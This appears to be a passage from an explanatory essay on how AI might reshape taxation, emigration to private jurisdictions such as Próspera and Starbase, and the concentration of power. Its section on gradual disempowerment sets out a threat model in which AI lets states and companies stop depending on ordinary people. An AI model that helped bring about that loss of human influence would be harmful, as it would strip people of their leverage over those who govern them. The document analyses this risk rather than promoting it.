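| Labor's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Most it can raise, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

American governments collect about 25% of output in taxes. On these assumptions, no labor tax could raise 25% of output once labor's share fell below about 29%. Output might grow so fast that the tax still raised more dollars than today, but people who had lost their wages would also need more help.

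Korinek and Lockwood next consider taxes on consumption, such as value-added tax (VAT). Under a constant consumption tax of 25%, $20 of every $100 people spend goes to tax. This has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on everyone's existing wealth, so owners of capital also pay when they spend. Unlike a yearly tax on the returns to capital, it doesn't make saving less attractive, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or later. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of roughly 37.5% could replace all American taxes.

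Such high rates would encourage people to evade the tax or produce more at home. If this limited how high the rate could go, Korinek and Lockwood would add some tax on the returns to capital. They would also tax land, radio spectrum and other things in fixed supply, because taxing them doesn't reduce the amount available.

Consumption taxes fail too if AI systems use most of the output themselves, for example to build more data centers. Humans might then consume only a small part of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI's capital to a growing tree that people can harvest. If they take too much now, less grows for later. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax on the AI's capital is

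τ = 1 − β

where β measures how much people value consumption next year compared with consumption now. With β at 0.96, the tax is 4% a year. If AI capital earned 20% a year and people cared more about keeping their consumption steady over time, the best rate would be about 11%, since people would want to enjoy some of the future growth now.

### Which of these taxes could people leave behind?

Korinek and Lockwood's recommendation to replace wage taxes with consumption taxes comes from a model in which nobody can leave the country. If people could leave, the change would give them a new reason to do so just before they start spending. Suppose an engineer earns $10 million over a career. A 20% wage tax collects $2 million by retirement. A 25% consumption tax collects the same amount if the engineer spends everything at home, but nothing if the engineer saves it all, retires to a private jurisdiction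 and spends it there.

Moving a company doesn't avoid consumption taxes in the same way, because VAT generally applies where the customer lives. If a company in Próspera sells an AI tutor to families in Germany, it has to charge them German VAT, which only the families could avoid by moving.

A yearly tax on AI capital would be easy to collect from an existing data center, but the owner can build the next one elsewhere. A 4% tax on a $50 billion site would cost $2 billion a year. Building in a country that charged 1% would save the owner $1.5 billion a year, enough to make up for a lot of inconvenience. Small zones can't power a site that large, so the competition would come from other states.

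Land taxes are the hardest to escape. A billionaire who leaves San Francisco can sell a house there, but the buyer takes over the tax bill.

### Britain without its top 1%

British tax statistics give a rough idea of what a state would lose if its highest earners left. *Personal Incomes Statistics 2023 to 2024* (2026), from the tax authority HMRC, covers about 36.7 million taxpayers. The top 1%, about 367,000 people, each had an income above £207,000. They paid 27.2% of all income tax, according to Financial Planning Today, or about £75 billion of the £274 billion total.

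If all of them left for private jurisdictions and took their companies and investments with them, Britain would lose the whole £75 billion and several other taxes. If they moved only their residence, Britain could still tax the rent from their British property, the profits of their British businesses and any work they did in Britain, but it collects little tax on dividends and interest paid to people who live abroad.

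The second column assumes that half of the £75 billion comes from pay, a quarter from dividends and interest, and a quarter from rents and business profits in Britain. It also assumes that these people still do a quarter of their paid work in Britain. British residence rules count days spent in the country, so people who worked there much more than that might become residents again. The figures for the other taxes are guesses.

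| Tax lost, £ billion a year | People and assets leave | Only residence moves |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 75 | 47 |
| National Insurance (payroll tax) | 16 | 12 |
| VAT and other taxes on spending | 8 | 6 |
| Corporation tax from their companies | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 114 | 65 |

The British government raised about £1,232 billion in 2025/26, according to the House of Commons Library. The larger loss is about 9% of that and the smaller one about 5%, though both would be somewhat higher as a share of 2023/24 receipts. Each remaining taxpayer would have to pay about £3,100 more a year to replace the larger loss, or £1,800 more to replace the smaller one. Public spending would hardly fall, because the people who left would be only about 1% of taxpayers and would claim few benefits.

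The calculation probably overstates the loss, because others would take over some of the leavers' jobs and businesses. But an exodus could be far from complete and still cause trouble. The top 100,000 taxpayers paid £54.9 billion in income and capital gains tax, according to Scottish Financial News' *Top 1% paid third of UK income tax and CGT bill*.

A departure on the scale that Jakobsen and colleagues measured would be much easier to absorb. If 2% of the top 1% left, Britain would lose about £1.5 billion in income tax, or £41 for each remaining taxpayer.

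### What happens to the leavers' companies

People who stay may also work for someone who leaves. Jakobsen and colleagues found that when a wealthy Swedish business owner emigrated, employment in the owner's companies fell by 33% and the companies' tax payments fell by 51%, mostly because some closed. But other Swedish firms absorbed 45% of the closed companies, and most employees suffered little lasting loss of earnings.

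The effect on the whole economy was small. A one-point increase in the top wealth tax rate would reduce total employment by 0.02%, or about 1,000 jobs in a country with five million workers. For every additional dollar the tax would otherwise raise, the government would lose 22 cents to migration and another 54 cents because people who stayed would save less, or avoid or evade more of the tax.

AI could make these losses larger or smaller. An owner whose company runs on AI agents could move all of its work abroad without persuading any employees to move. But the company might have had few local employees to lose.

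### Taxes that follow people

States have several ways to tax people who leave. An exit tax treats people as if they had sold their assets on the day they left. Suppose a founder's shares cost almost nothing and are now worth $100 million. At a rate of 25%, the founder owes $25 million on leaving, without having sold anything. Germany has an exit tax for people who own at least 1% of a company. Norway tightened its exit tax in 2024, after a number of rich Norwegians moved to Switzerland, and gives people up to 12 years to pay. Sweden has no formal exit tax but can tax gains that people realize within ten years of leaving, as Jakobsen and colleagues note.

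An exit tax covers only gains made before a person leaves. A founder who leaves while their company is worth $1 million owes very little, even if it is worth $1 billion five years later. So exit taxes may encourage ambitious founders to leave before they succeed.

The United States goes further than an exit tax by taxing its citizens even while they live abroad. This mainly affects high earners and people with investments, because an American abroad can exclude roughly $130,000 a year of pay. Few other countries tax their citizens abroad, partly because it is hard to collect from someone who never comes back. The United States can do it because foreign banks that want access to American markets have to report their American customers. Rich Americans who give up citizenship usually face an exit tax on gains above roughly $900,000.

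Even the American tax system has a large gap. People who actually live in Puerto Rico, a US territory, generally owe no federal income tax on income from the island, and its government has used low rates to attract investors from the mainland. Investors who move there keep their American passports and can fly back to the mainland without a visa. A private jurisdiction in Honduras would struggle to match that combination of low taxes and easy travel.

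### The 15% minimum tax

More than 135 countries and territories agreed in 2021 that multinational groups with yearly sales of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. If a group pays less than 15% in some country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

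Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a zone that taxes profits at 1%, about Próspera's rate, and has no other business in the host country. It pays the zone €1 million. The rule exempts a small amount of profit based on the group's payroll and equipment there. With a payroll of €10 million and equipment worth €20 million, the exemption for 2026 is

0.094 × 10 + 0.074 × 20 = €2.4 million

Another government can then collect 14% of the remaining €97.6 million, or about €13.7 million. The group's total bill is €14.7 million, barely less than the €15 million it would have paid in a country with a 15% rate. The revenue the zone gave up goes to Germany or the host state. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which had long used low taxes to attract companies, both introduced a 15% top-up tax in 2025 to collect the money themselves.

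The largest exemption is for American companies. Since January 2026, groups with an American parent have been exempt from top-up taxes on their profits in other countries, though the country where they earn a profit can still collect its own top-up tax. The United States has a separate minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, which would bring the total rate on a profit taxed at 1% in a zone to about 13%, compared with a federal rate of 21% at home. A zone can therefore still save a big American AI company some money, unless the host state collects the top-up.

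Smaller companies are exempt from the minimum tax, including most of those a new zone could realistically attract. There is no equivalent minimum tax for individuals. In 2024, Gabriel Zucman proposed to the G20 governments that billionaires pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, but the G20 has not adopted the proposal. For now, a zone's tax advantages are greatest for rich individuals and small companies, while large companies would have to come mainly for faster permits or looser rules.

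### Does competition make governments better?

Some economists welcome the threat of exit. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Power to Tax* (1980) that governments try to collect as much money as they can, much like monopolists, and that voters can't fully control them. If people and companies can leave, a wasteful government has to offer better services or lower taxes, roughly as Tiebout's towns do.

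The evidence is mixed. In 1985, Wallace Oates found no clear sign that governments were smaller where many local authorities competed. Caroline Hoxby reported in 2000 that American cities with more school districts had better results and lower spending. Jesse Rothstein reanalyzed the data in 2007 and found that the results depended heavily on how Hoxby had counted the streams used to predict the number of districts.

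Competition between countries has clearly reduced company tax rates. The average rate in rich countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% in recent years. Yet company taxes still raise about the same share of national output as before, because profits have grown. This is evidence against the fear that competition would destroy the tax, but it doesn't show much about whether governments became less wasteful.

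People who can't move seem to have borne some of the cost of tax competition. Peter Egger, Sergey Nigai and Nora Strecker found in *The Taxing Deed of Globalization* (2019) that globalization since the mid-1990s had raised taxes on middle-class workers in rich countries and lowered them for the top 1%. If AI made the top 1% even more mobile, governments would have a reason to keep shifting taxes from them to the middle class.

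Competition between governments is most useful when people who leave give up the services as well as the taxes, as the families in Tiebout's model do. An investor who is officially resident in a zone, but still flies to London for surgery and owns companies that hire graduates of British universities, has shown only that they prefer lower taxes. Britain could fund lower taxes by cutting waste or by closing a clinic, and the investor would not notice which it had done.

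A government may also cut taxes to keep people who would have stayed anyway. The Swedish and Danish evidence suggests that a higher wealth tax would have raised money even after accounting for everyone who left. If AI makes the threat of exit more believable, rich people could get lower taxes without leaving.

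## Would easier exit spread power or concentrate it?

Easier exit could spread power by giving some people a refuge from a bad government, but it could also concentrate power, because the owner of a private jurisdiction would usually gain more of it than the residents. In company towns, conditions were tolerable for workers when rival employers wanted to hire them and outside courts could overrule the owner. If AI did most of the work, employers would have less reason to compete for workers. The largest AI companies would probably do better to influence the governments they already operate under than to leave.

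### The case for many small jurisdictions

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, defends new communities in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025). He thinks modern societies are easier for a dictator to take over because they have powerful states and corporations at the top, individuals at the bottom and too little in between. In 2023 he brought about 200 people to Montenegro for two months to try living as a new kind of community. He now wants such groups to have permanent homes and some countries to host zones with their own rules.

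Much of his argument depends on the new jurisdictions being small. Someone with a radical theory of government does less harm by trying it on volunteers in a remote place than by winning a national election with it. The founders also give up the customers and colleagues they would have in a big city, so they have to offer people something better. Próspera, for example, is trying to replace some detailed regulation with compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand sensible precautions. But Buterin notes that the zone had only one insurer, which it ran itself, so the experiment had hardly begun.

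Exit also lets people escape persecution, and AI could make that more important, because a government that could track everyone by face and read every message would not need many informers to find its opponents. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe's division into rival states once protected unorthodox thinkers. The philosopher Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant, moved to Rotterdam in 1681 after Louis XIV closed the academy where he taught, and published work there that he could not have published in France.

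The Dutch Republic could protect Bayle because it had an army and a navy, but a dissident in a private zone is safe only while the host state refuses to hand them over. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, recorded more than 1,200 cases from 2014 to 2024 in which governments physically attacked, abducted or forced home people who had fled abroad, often with the host country's help.

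A zone can't admit refugees by itself. Buterin suggests that a host government could approve a community, which would then submit a list of 100 to 1,000 people for automatic visas. That would help a circle of programmers more than a refugee family whom nobody in the community knows.

Supporters also expect rulers to treat their subjects better if those subjects can leave. This already works in temporary communities, where unhappy members can start their own version. One group interested in longevity, for example, has split in two. But people in a village that lasts a month haven't bought homes there, so leaving is easier for them than it would be for homeowners in a permanent zone. Buterin has also noticed that organizers tend to lose interest in new forms of government and legal autonomy, so these events provide little evidence about how people would govern a permanent zone.

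### Zones as a way around voters

The historian Quinn Slobodian looks at many of the same places in *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023) and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that zones let businesses and their political allies put taxes, property and labor rules beyond the reach of voters without openly abolishing democracy.

One of his examples is Ciskei, a territory that apartheid South Africa declared independent in 1981 and no other country recognized. Free-market advisers helped its government cut taxes and regulations in the 1980s. Supporters considered Ciskei an experiment in economic freedom, but the police repressed trade unions and South Africa subsidized the factories' wages. Many of the workers had lost their South African citizenship, so they had little freedom to go elsewhere, while the factory owners had chosen to come and could leave.

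Slobodian shows convincingly that supposedly independent zones often rely on a state's money and police. His cases are less useful for judging zones in general because he chose them to illustrate a political movement. Most of the world's thousands of economic zones are industrial estates whose managers make no laws.

Hong Kong, another of his examples, supports both sides. Under British rule its people could not elect their government, and even after the handover to China in 1997, business and professional groups chose a large part of the legislature. Yet its population grew from about 600,000 in 1945 to more than two million in the early 1950s, partly because many people fled civil war and communist rule on the mainland. For them, an undemocratic place with decent courts was much better than the alternative. The refuge lasted as long as China tolerated it. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national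 security law, and Britain could do little except offer visas.

### Coal camps and Pullman

In the early twentieth century, most miners in southern West Virginia rented their houses from a coal company, and many bought their food in its store. The economic historian Price Fishback tested the popular belief that these stores trapped miners in debt. In *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?* (1986), he found that company stores usually charged about as much as nearby independent stores and that most miners did not owe large debts. Hundreds of mines competed for workers, so a company that overcharged in its store had to pay more in wages or lose miners to another camp.

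Competition among mines did not protect a miner who wanted to join a union, because most mines opposed unions. A miner who lost his job could also lose his home within days. In Matewan in 1920, private detectives evicted union miners' families from company houses, and ten people died in the gunfight that followed.

George Pullman's town near Chicago offered better housing than most workers could find elsewhere. When orders for railway cars collapsed in 1893, his company cut wages by about a quarter but kept rents the same. Workers went on strike the next year, and the federal government sent troops to end the nationwide railway boycott that followed. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the homes.

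A court also intervened in Chickasaw, Alabama, a town owned by a shipbuilding company. The company had banned a Jehovah's Witness, Grace Marsh, from handing out religious leaflets on its sidewalk. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that people in a company town kept their constitutional right to free speech, even though the company owned the streets. A court with authority over the company could enforce Marsh's rights, so she didn't have to buy a share in the town or persuade its owner.

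### Bargaining with a weak host

A private jurisdiction can also weaken the state that hosts it. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, an American banana trader, financed an armed expedition that helped return former president Manuel Bonilla to power in Honduras. Bonilla's government then gave Zemurray's company land and tax exemptions. Hondurans therefore had good reason to distrust foreign founders long before Próspera.

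Today's founders are more likely to use lawyers, but the government they deal with may be much poorer than they are. The AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX had $7.56 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). At that rate, it would take in about $30 billion a year, not far below Honduras's annual economic output, although revenue and output measure different things.

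Poor countries also compete with each other to attract zones. Suppose a zone would be worth $50 million a year to any one of ten similar countries. If nine have already offered tax breaks and subsidies worth $40 million a year, the tenth does better by offering $45 million than by getting nothing. The founder ends up with most of the benefit, even if no official takes a bribe.

The host's bargaining position improves once the founder has built something. The economist Raymond Vernon described this change, later known as the "obsolescing bargain", in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A company can threaten to build its mine elsewhere, but it can't move a finished mine, so governments often demand a larger share once it is built. Honduras turned against Próspera after the investors had put up buildings. A company that consisted mostly of software and AI agents could leave within weeks, so the host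 might never be able to improve its terms.

Buterin hopes for a compromise between fixed privileges and sudden repeal. The zone's agreement would define some privileges as numbers, which each new government could raise or lower by a moderate amount. For instance, a government might choose a tax rate between 4% and 8%. A politician who had campaigned against the zone could then reduce its privileges without closing it.

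He also reports that Próspera gives 12% of its tax revenue to Honduras. Even with a generous estimate of residents' pay, 12% of the zone's income tax would be only about $76,500 a year, too little to win over many voters.

### When rulers no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to worry about public and private rulers alike. They argue that people influence governments and economies both deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and simply because governments and companies depend on their work. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without people's work. Workers receive about 60% of American income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so a government that ruined its people would soon run out of money.

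AI could end companies' and states' dependence on ordinary people without any sudden takeover. Companies would replace workers to keep up with rivals. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or let them vote. Rulers have also needed ordinary people as soldiers, and drones could reduce that need. Kulveit and colleagues also expect these effects to reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against laws that would protect those workers.

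A related argument is that AI could affect governments as oil does, a danger some writers call the "intelligence curse". Governments funded by oil don't need productive taxpayers, and some neglect their people badly. In Equatorial Guinea, oil wealth has gone mostly to the president's circle. Oman had a similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year from 1995 to 2014, but it built clinics and schools. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010.

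The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion in the 1970s and used public services to win support. So a ruler may look after people because they might revolt, even if their work isn't needed. AI surveillance and armed drones might take away that protection as well.

Both arguments have critics. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied more than a century of data in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing oil income did not generally make countries less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Rich countries also spend about 8% of their output on public pensions for people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote.

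Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that gradual disempowerment would happen if developers could make each AI system faithfully serve the people it works for. People could then ask their AI systems what was going wrong and how to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that faithful systems would not be enough, because companies and states that kept humans in charge could still lose to those that didn't. Greenblatt's argument is stronger for people who own capital or can vote, since their AI systems would have something to bargain with.

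Private jurisdictions often give residents no such vote, so the argument about dependence applies more strongly to them. But outside income alone wouldn't make an operator neglect its residents. Suppose 1,000 residents each pay $1,500 a year, and a clinic costs $200,000 a year to run. If closing the clinic would drive away 200 residents, the operator would lose $300,000 in fees, so it should keep the clinic open even if a data center pays it another $50 million a year.

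But if AI takes the residents' jobs and they can afford to pay only $500 each, closing the clinic saves the operator $200,000 and loses it only $100,000. The data center also weakens the residents' threat to leave together. If they all left, the operator would lose about 3% of its income, whereas without the data center it would lose all of it.

An operator can also get rid of people it no longer needs, which a state usually can't do. International human rights law generally obliges a country to let its own citizens in, however poor or ill they become. A private city can decline to renew a resident's contract, and the host state then has to support the person who leaves. But an operator has no army and can't close the host's borders to keep people in, so residents have more reason to fear being evicted than being prevented from leaving.

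### Disney's district in Florida

Disney had something close to its own local government for 56 years. In 1967 Florida's legislature created the Reedy Creek Improvement District on about 25,000 acres near Orlando, where the company was planning Walt Disney World. The district could build roads and drains, run a fire service, issue bonds and set its own building codes. It also had permission to build an airport and a nuclear power plant, though it never built the nuclear plant.

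Landowners elected the district's five supervisors with one vote per acre, and Disney owned most of the land. The few dozen people who lived there were mostly Disney employees and their families. They could vote in two tiny cities inside the district but had almost no say over the district itself. This arrangement worked well for the company and for tourists, and the company had good reason to maintain the roads to its own hotels.

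In 2022 Disney criticized a Florida law restricting what schools could teach about sexual orientation and gender identity. Governor Ron DeSantis and the legislature responded by moving to dissolve Disney's special district. Dissolving it might have left local taxpayers with about $1 billion of its debt, so in February 2023 the legislature kept the district but let the governor appoint the board. Just before losing control, the old board signed agreements giving Disney power over development for decades. One clause was to last until 21 years after the death of the last surviving descendant of King Charles III who was alive at the signing. The new board and the legislature declared the agreements void.

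Disney sued the governor for punishing its speech, and a federal judge dismissed the case in January 2024. The two sides settled a separate case that March. In June, the board approved a new 15-year development plan that allowed Disney to expand its parks, and the company expected to invest up to $17 billion.

The takeover shows that a state can withdraw long-held municipal powers from one of the world's best-known companies. Whether this restrained private power or abused public power depends partly on why the state acted. If a governor can take over a company's local government because the company criticized a law, other companies may become more careful about what they say. Disney lost its board but kept its land, its customers, and its value to Florida as a source of jobs and taxes, which gave it more lasting power than the district did.

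### Starbase in Texas

Starbase is the clearest current case of an AI company with a local government next door. In May 2025, voters around SpaceX's launch site in south Texas voted 212 to 6 to make the area a city. It has about 500 people, mostly SpaceX employees, and in September 2026 it was looking for a part-time judge, a clerk and a prosecutor (Koithan 2026, *Elon Musk's Texas city Starbase staffing up to build its own government*).

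SpaceX had meanwhile become an AI company too, by merging with Musk's xAI early in 2026. xAI took the name SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). The combined company owns Colossus 2, the giant data center in Memphis.

Starbase can tax property, regulate building and use eminent domain (taking private land for public use in return for payment). But it is an ordinary Texas city. Until it has more than 5,000 residents, it can't write its own charter and has only the powers that state law gives small cities. State courts and state criminal law apply there in full.

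In 2025 the city warned landowners that new zoning might take away their right to keep using their property as they did. Texas law requires that wording in such notices, so it was not a special threat from SpaceX. But SpaceX, the landowners' neighbor, employed most of the people who had elected the city's leaders.

Starbase later let SpaceX leave an inconvenient jurisdiction without leaving the county, when the company wanted to build a $24 billion data center. In August 2026, nearby Brownsville agreed to release about 445 acres from its city limits at SpaceX's request, in return for up to $220 million for water and sewage projects (Garcia, 2026, *SpaceX to fund Brownsville water projects in exchange for land*). The land is now in Starbase. KRGV's *SpaceX to build $24 billion data center in South Texas, sidestepping moratorium* (2026) reports that this let the company avoid a local ban on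 new data centers.

SpaceX then asked Starbase for a property tax break. Greenwood (2026), in *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*, found in city records that two of the three commissioners due to consider the request on December 9, including the mayor, work for SpaceX. The third works remotely for a pharmaceutical company. If the commission agrees, SpaceX will largely be excusing itself from paying for a city that serves its own employees, so the harm to anyone else is limited.

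The county's taxes matter to far more people. SpaceX also asked Cameron County to waive all property tax on the project for ten years. At an illustrative rate of 0.4%, the tax on a $24 billion site would be $96 million in the first year. County commissioners voted 3–2 against pursuing the request, according to *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* (Edwards, 2026). The same week, the state's environmental agency allowed the site to have 35 gas turbines, which may emit up to 248 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The people who breathe that air don't all live in Starbase, and most can't vote there.

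SpaceX also wants more land. Landowners and activists worry about the environment around the site as the city of Starbase seeks to expand (Leaños, 2026, *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas*). Some people also feared that a possible land deal with the state would give SpaceX control of a public beach, but the city said the beach was not for sale (Garcia, 2026, *Starbase says Boca Chica beach not part of potential land deal*).

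Control of the company is probably concentrated too. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 8.2 billion Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares. If each Class B share carries ten votes, as founders' shares often do in American companies with two classes, the Class B owners have 87% of the votes with 39% of the shares. A few people could then choose who runs the company that employs most of the city's voters.

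Starbase has made it easier for SpaceX to choose its local rules, but most of what the company needs still depends on governments it doesn't control. Texas lawmakers have filed a bill that would stop cities and counties from giving data centers tax breaks, according to *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX's hometown* (Hiar and Webb, 2026).

### Leaving a state or influencing it

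Buterin fears technology companies that take over governments more than those that try to avoid them. He thinks companies and states should check each other, and that this stops when they work together against everyone else. In his experience, people who start building new communities become less interested in taking over countries, so he treats exit as a substitute for seeking political power.

That may be true of the people he knows, but the richest supporters of exit tend to pursue both. Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman back the campaign for Freedom Cities, which consists largely of lobbying Congress. Musk has Starbase, and Hiar and Webb reported that he also spent more than $440 million trying to limit Democratic gains in the 2026 elections. SpaceX has also used milder forms of exit, moving its headquarters from California and its legal home from Delaware to Texas.

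Threatening to leave can itself influence policy. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, then said a few days later that it had no plans to leave. *TIME* reported that OpenAI had also lobbied European officials to weaken the draft, and that the European Parliament's version included some of the changes it wanted.

A large AI company would usually prefer lobbying against a rule to moving abroad. Suppose it has $30 billion in yearly sales and a new rule costs it 2% of that, or $600 million a year. If 90% of its customers live in countries that apply the rule to any company selling there, moving saves only $60 million a year, minus the cost of the move. If it spends $100 million on lobbying and has a one-in-three chance of getting the rule repealed, it can expect to save $200 million in the first year.

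National governments also have things to offer AI companies that a small zone doesn't. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The same year OpenAI asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A friendly national government can also help a company get chips and electricity, while a zone can exempt it from a few rules on a small site.

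A biotech start-up with a banned treatment can't spend $100 million on lobbying, but its patients can fly to Próspera. Exit may therefore help small companies challenge large ones, which is one of the better arguments that it spreads power.

Influence can also fail. Democrats won the Texas governorship and the state House despite Musk's spending. According to Edwards, the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to halt data center approvals until Texans have better protection. If many governments became that hostile, exit would look more attractive to large AI companies. But they would still need land and electricity on a scale that only states control. SpaceX, for example, told investors it planned at least 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2027, more than ten times the output of the turbines at Starbase.

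### What would decide the outcome

Residents have more power over an operator if they can leave without losing much. Suppose someone owns a $300,000 home in a private city and the operator doubles the yearly fee from $1,500 to $3,000. If unhappy residents all try to sell and prices fall by 10%, leaving costs the owner $30,000. That equals twenty years of the increase, so most people would stay and pay the higher fee. A host state could require the operator to buy homes back at a price set by an independent valuer before any such change. It could also forbid leases that end when a worker loses a job, the rule that made coal companies so powerful.

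Votes can protect people who don't want to leave, but how well depends on who holds them. Reedy Creek gave landowners votes in proportion to their acreage, and Próspera's company appointees can block any rule. Starbase gives each adult citizen one vote, but most voters have the same employer. A city with several large employers, or many self-employed residents, would be harder for one company to control even under the same election rules.

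Courts outside the operator's control matter most to people who are outnumbered. Grace Marsh would probably have lost a vote in Chickasaw, and she couldn't have afforded to start a rival town. A court can protect such people only if the operator can't choose the judges or cut off their pay, and somebody will enforce the decision. The courts that meet these conditions are usually the host state's, so a zone completely outside their jurisdiction deprives its residents of one of their best protections.

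AI adds a danger that older company towns didn't have, because many separate jurisdictions could depend on the same supplier. Economists measure concentration with an "effective number" of suppliers,

*n* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … )

where each *s* is one supplier's share of the market. Suppose 100 independent zones buy their AI from three companies, which serve 60, 30 and 10 of them. The effective number is 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 2.2. The largest supplier could change how permits, lessons and security cameras work in 60 zones with a single update. Open-weight models would reduce this power if zones kept working copies and could switch quickly. Otherwise a world with 100 new governments might give one AI company more influence than any of the people who founded them.
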